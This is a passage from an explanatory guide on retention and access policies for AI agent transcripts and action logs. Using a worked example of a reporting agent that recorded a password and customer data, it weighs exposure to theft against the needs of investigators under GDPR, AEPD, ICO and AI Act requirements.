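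The guide recommends strict retention periods, set separately for each category of data and each component, and leaves the number of days to the organisation. It also suggests a selective "no log" policy. A component that serves several purposes, such as a language model, would record only the source and type of each request, and the organisation would keep the content in its own log for each purpose. If the reporting agent worked this way, the password would be in one store under the company's control and not in the provider's logs as well. But if an intruder wiped that store, the investigator would have no second copy.

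The same guide also calls for extensive logging. To trace data, the AEPD wants records of the information the agent processed at each reasoning step, the sources it read and the services it used, including inputs and outputs. To make decisions repeatable, it suggests keeping the inputs, the intermediate data and the settings that control the model's randomness. Doing all of this for every session would create much the same archive that the retention advice is meant to prevent. The guide reduces this conflict by asking only for information needed for traceability and security, pseudonymised and with an expiry date, but it does not resolve the case where an investigator needs the exact text.

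Other European work is less detailed. Mondaq's legal overview *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, sees a risk that persistent memory will lead to unexpected retention and use of personal data. The developer article *From Rights to Runtime* lists memory controls and readable activity logs among the steps for implementing GDPR rights in software.

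The United Kingdom has its own version of the GDPR, but the AI Act is not UK law. A British company that uses an agent only in the UK must therefore limit how long it stores personal data, but is not bound by the Act's six-month minimum for logs. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, has discussed agents in a report. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* stresses that organisations must be open about why they collect personal information and use it in ways people would reasonably expect. *Next steps*, also from the ICO, describes the report as early-stage thinking and warns readers not to treat it as guidance. On 29 May, the ICO (2026) said it planned dedicated guidance on agents for 2026/27. For now, a British company choosing a retention period has general principles to work from but no official figure.

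### What each extra day costs

Suppose the reporting agent is popular and runs 200 sessions a day, and 2 per cent of the transcripts contain a credential that works when the agent records it. That adds four such transcripts a day. After the archive has filled up, the number at rest is

N = s × f × R,

where s is the number of sessions per day, f is the share with a live credential and R is the retention period in days. Keeping full transcripts for 180 days leaves 200 × 0.02 × 180 = 720 of them on disk. Keeping them for 30 days leaves 120.

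Not every credential in the archive still works when a thief arrives. If the company makes credentials expire L days after the session, the number of transcripts with a usable one is

U = s × f × min(R, L).

If the credentials expire after seven days, U is 200 × 0.02 × 7 = 28, whether the company keeps transcripts for 30 days or 180. Shortening the credentials' life from indefinite to seven days therefore protects the company's systems more than cutting retention from 180 days to 30, and it doesn't destroy any evidence. But the company can't do this for every login. The password in the settings file had no expiry date, and if nobody had changed it, every transcript containing it would have remained useful to a thief.

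Customer data doesn't expire. If one session in ten includes customer rows, an archive that keeps transcripts for 180 days holds 3,600 with customer data, and one that keeps them for 30 days holds 600. Protecting the people in the records is therefore a stronger reason for a short retention period than protecting the passwords.

Keeping records also has a downside even if nobody steals them. The AEPD distinguishes risks, which may not materialise, from effects that are certain, and gives the recording of all of a person's communications as an example of the latter. A sales manager who knows that the company keeps every request for six months may ask the agent fewer questions, even if nobody ever reads the records.

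The best reply to the argument from theft is that a short retention period helps less against an intruder who stays. Someone who copies the archive once gets the records from one retention period, while someone who stays for 45 days also gets the records created in that time. With four credential-bearing transcripts a day, the intruder who stays gets 300 of them under a 30-day period and 900 under a 180-day one, so the advantage of the shorter period falls from sixfold for a single copy to threefold. This is a reason to watch for intruders as well as delete records, but a threefold difference is still worth having.

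### What each lost day costs

The argument for long retention is that people often discover harm late. If the company learns on day 45 that something went wrong in a session on day 0, an investigator can still read the whole session under a 180-day retention period, but under a 30-day period the transcript will have been gone for 15 days. In the running example, the stranger's logins came to light after two months.

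Real leaks can last much longer. Half of the repositories in Apiiro's search had exposed a secret for at least 217 days, so even a 180-day archive would often have been too short for an owner who began investigating when Apiiro published. That figure measures how long the secrets were public, and some owners may have noticed earlier and done nothing. It is still a reason not to choose 30 days just because many products default to it. A fixed short period can also help a dishonest employee, who only has to wait until the transcript is deleted before using what was in it.

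Keeping transcripts for a few more months may add very little. A company can check this by listing how many days it took to discover each past incident. Suppose ten incidents took 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, 16, 28, 45, 70 and 210 days to discover. A 30-day retention period would have covered seven of them, and a 90-day period nine. Extending the period from 90 to 180 days would have covered no more, but would have doubled the number of stored transcripts with live credentials from 360 to 720. The list understates the value of long retention because it leaves out incidents that nobody discovered, perhaps for lack of records. But the company can show it to a regulator to justify its retention period.

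### Keeping content briefly and actions for longer

The two arguments concern different parts of the record. A thief wants the content, meaning the passwords, rows and messages. An investigator on day 45 usually needs to know first what the agent did, when, and which outside services it contacted, and can learn that from a much smaller record.

The company can therefore keep full transcripts for a short time and an action log for longer. For each step, the log would record the time, session number, a code for the user, the tool name, the server contacted, the result size and whether the call succeeded. It would leave out arguments and outputs, and it would include a website's name but not the full address, which can contain search terms. A suitable schedule for the reporting agent might look like this.

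| Record | Kept for | Who can open it | What is left on day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 30 days | Named investigators, for a stated reason | Nothing, unless someone placed a hold |
| Action log without content | 180 days | Security team | Tools, servers, times and sizes |
| Timing traces in the monitoring service | 7 days | Developers | Nothing |
| Long-term memory | While the task continues, with a check every 90 days | The manager | Any notes the agent made |
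| Transcript under a hold | Until the case closes, with a monthly review | Investigators on that case | The whole session |

On day 45 the action log would show that the agent read a file, queried the database, received a result the size of fifty rows, changed a file, and contacted no server except the company's database and the model's provider. A leak through an unfamiliar website would therefore be unlikely. The log wouldn't show which file the agent read, because the file's name is an argument of the call. It also wouldn't show whether that file contained the password, unless the company also stores a keyed pseudonym for each credential it detects, as in the method for linking redacted records.

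A hold suspends deletion for particular records. It can't bring back a transcript that the software has already deleted, so it works only if somebody suspects a problem within the first 30 days. The company can improve the odds by having software place a temporary hold when a session looks unusual, for example because the agent contacted a new server or read far more rows than normal. If this flags 1 per cent of sessions and the company keeps those for the full 180 days, the archive holds about 6,300 full transcripts instead of 36,000. About 126 of them would contain a credential that was live when recorded if flagged sessions are typical, or 420 if every flagged session contains one, compared with 720 in the larger archive.

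The weakness is that the manager's session looked ordinary. An agent repairing a report is supposed to open the settings file and query the database, so no sensible rule would have flagged the session. In cases like that, the company has to accept that after 30 days it will know what the agent did but no longer have the text. If it can't accept that for some tasks, such as payments, it can keep their full transcripts longer.

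A hold should also name the sessions it covers, the reason for it and the person responsible, and it should end when the investigation does. If one of the fifty customers asks for erasure during the hold, the company may be able to keep her row for a legal claim, but it should stop using the row for anything else and delete it afterwards.

Backups can lengthen every retention period in the schedule. If the company keeps backups for 30 days, a transcript that the software deletes on day 30 can remain in a backup until day 60, and the number of stored transcripts with live credentials rises from 120 to as many as 240. The company can avoid this by encrypting each day's transcripts with a separate key and destroying that key 30 days later, provided the keys are not in the same backups.

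### Who may open a transcript

Separate keys can also limit what each reader can see. The security team holds the key to the action log but not the one to the transcripts, and the storage administrator has neither. An intruder who takes over any one of these accounts gets at most part of the record. This protects the central archive, but the manager's laptop still has plain-text transcripts, so the company also has to shorten the local retention period.

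Reading a transcript should require a reason that somebody else has approved. Suppose the investigator wants to know how the stranger got the password. The investigator searches the action log for the manager's sessions that contacted the database and finds 14. The investigator then requests access to those 14 sessions, giving the incident and an end date, and a colleague approves the request. The other transcripts from the past 30 days, nearly 6,000, stay closed. The AEPD suggests a similar two-person check for automatic processes that strongly affect people's rights, and it advises temporary constraints on any increase in an account's privileges.

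The system should also record who opened which transcript, when and why, and store this record where those people can't change it. Anthropic does the same for its own reviewers. The log deters people from opening transcripts out of curiosity only if somebody looks at it, so the company might have someone outside the security team check a sample each month. Emergencies need an exception, so an investigator who has to act at night could open a transcript alone, as long as someone reviews the reason the next day.

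Developers and line managers will often want more access than they need. Developers ask for transcripts to fix faults, but they can usually work with a redacted copy or a test session with made-up data. Line managers may want to see how their staff use the agent. The ICO's point about expectations applies here, because an employee who accepted logging for security would not reasonably expect the logs to be used in a performance review. The AEPD accepts in its guide that tracing can help an employer prevent abuse by staff, but warns that logs and memory can amount to a profile of each user. A company that wants to use its logs to evaluate staff should treat this as a new purpose, justify it and tell staff first. Under the AI Act, an AI system that evaluates workers from those logs might be high-risk.

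Suppliers' access also needs limits. The AEPD generally treats an outside service that handles personal data for an organisation as that organisation's processor, so the GDPR requires a contract governing what the service does with the data. The AEPD advises checking the terms when choosing a service and whenever they change, since providers sometimes change them unilaterally. The theft of Cursor's traces through a supplier's exposed key suggests technical limits as well. A company could give each supplier its own key, valid for days instead of months, to a folder containing only the sessions that supplier needs. After a leak, the company would then know which copy the thief had taken.

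### Telling the people in the records

The sales manager may not know that the agent keeps a transcript, and the fifty customers almost certainly don't. The GDPR requires the company to inform both about its use of their data, including how long it keeps the data or how it decides that period. Using an agent can change what the company has to tell them, even when its purpose stays the same. The AEPD points out that if an agent sends personal data to another organisation's model, the company must tell the users and the people the data is about that there is a new recipient.

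A useful notice to staff would state that the agent records their requests and everything it reads on their behalf, that the full text is kept for 30 days and the action log for 180, and who can open each. It should also warn them not to type passwords. The company's privacy notice to customers can name the model's provider, give the same retention periods and explain how to ask for a copy or for erasure. People whose details turn up by accident, such as someone mentioned in a customer's email, are the hardest to reach. The GDPR doesn't require the company to inform people individually where that would take disproportionate effort, but the company still has to protect their data, for example by publishing the information and keeping such text for a short time.

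Article 26 of the AI Act will also require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Organisations will have to tell people when a high-risk system covered by Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. An applicant screened by an agent would therefore learn about the agent, but the article doesn't require the organisation to describe its logs to her. That information has to come from the GDPR notice.

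People who are told about the records may ask to see them. The AEPD expects that a justified access request could cover a person's own prompts. If the manager asks for them, the company has to find the sessions by the manager's code in the action log, open the transcripts that still exist and remove the customers' details before handing anything over. A short retention period makes this much easier, because after 30 days the company could give the manager the action log and explain that it has deleted the rest.
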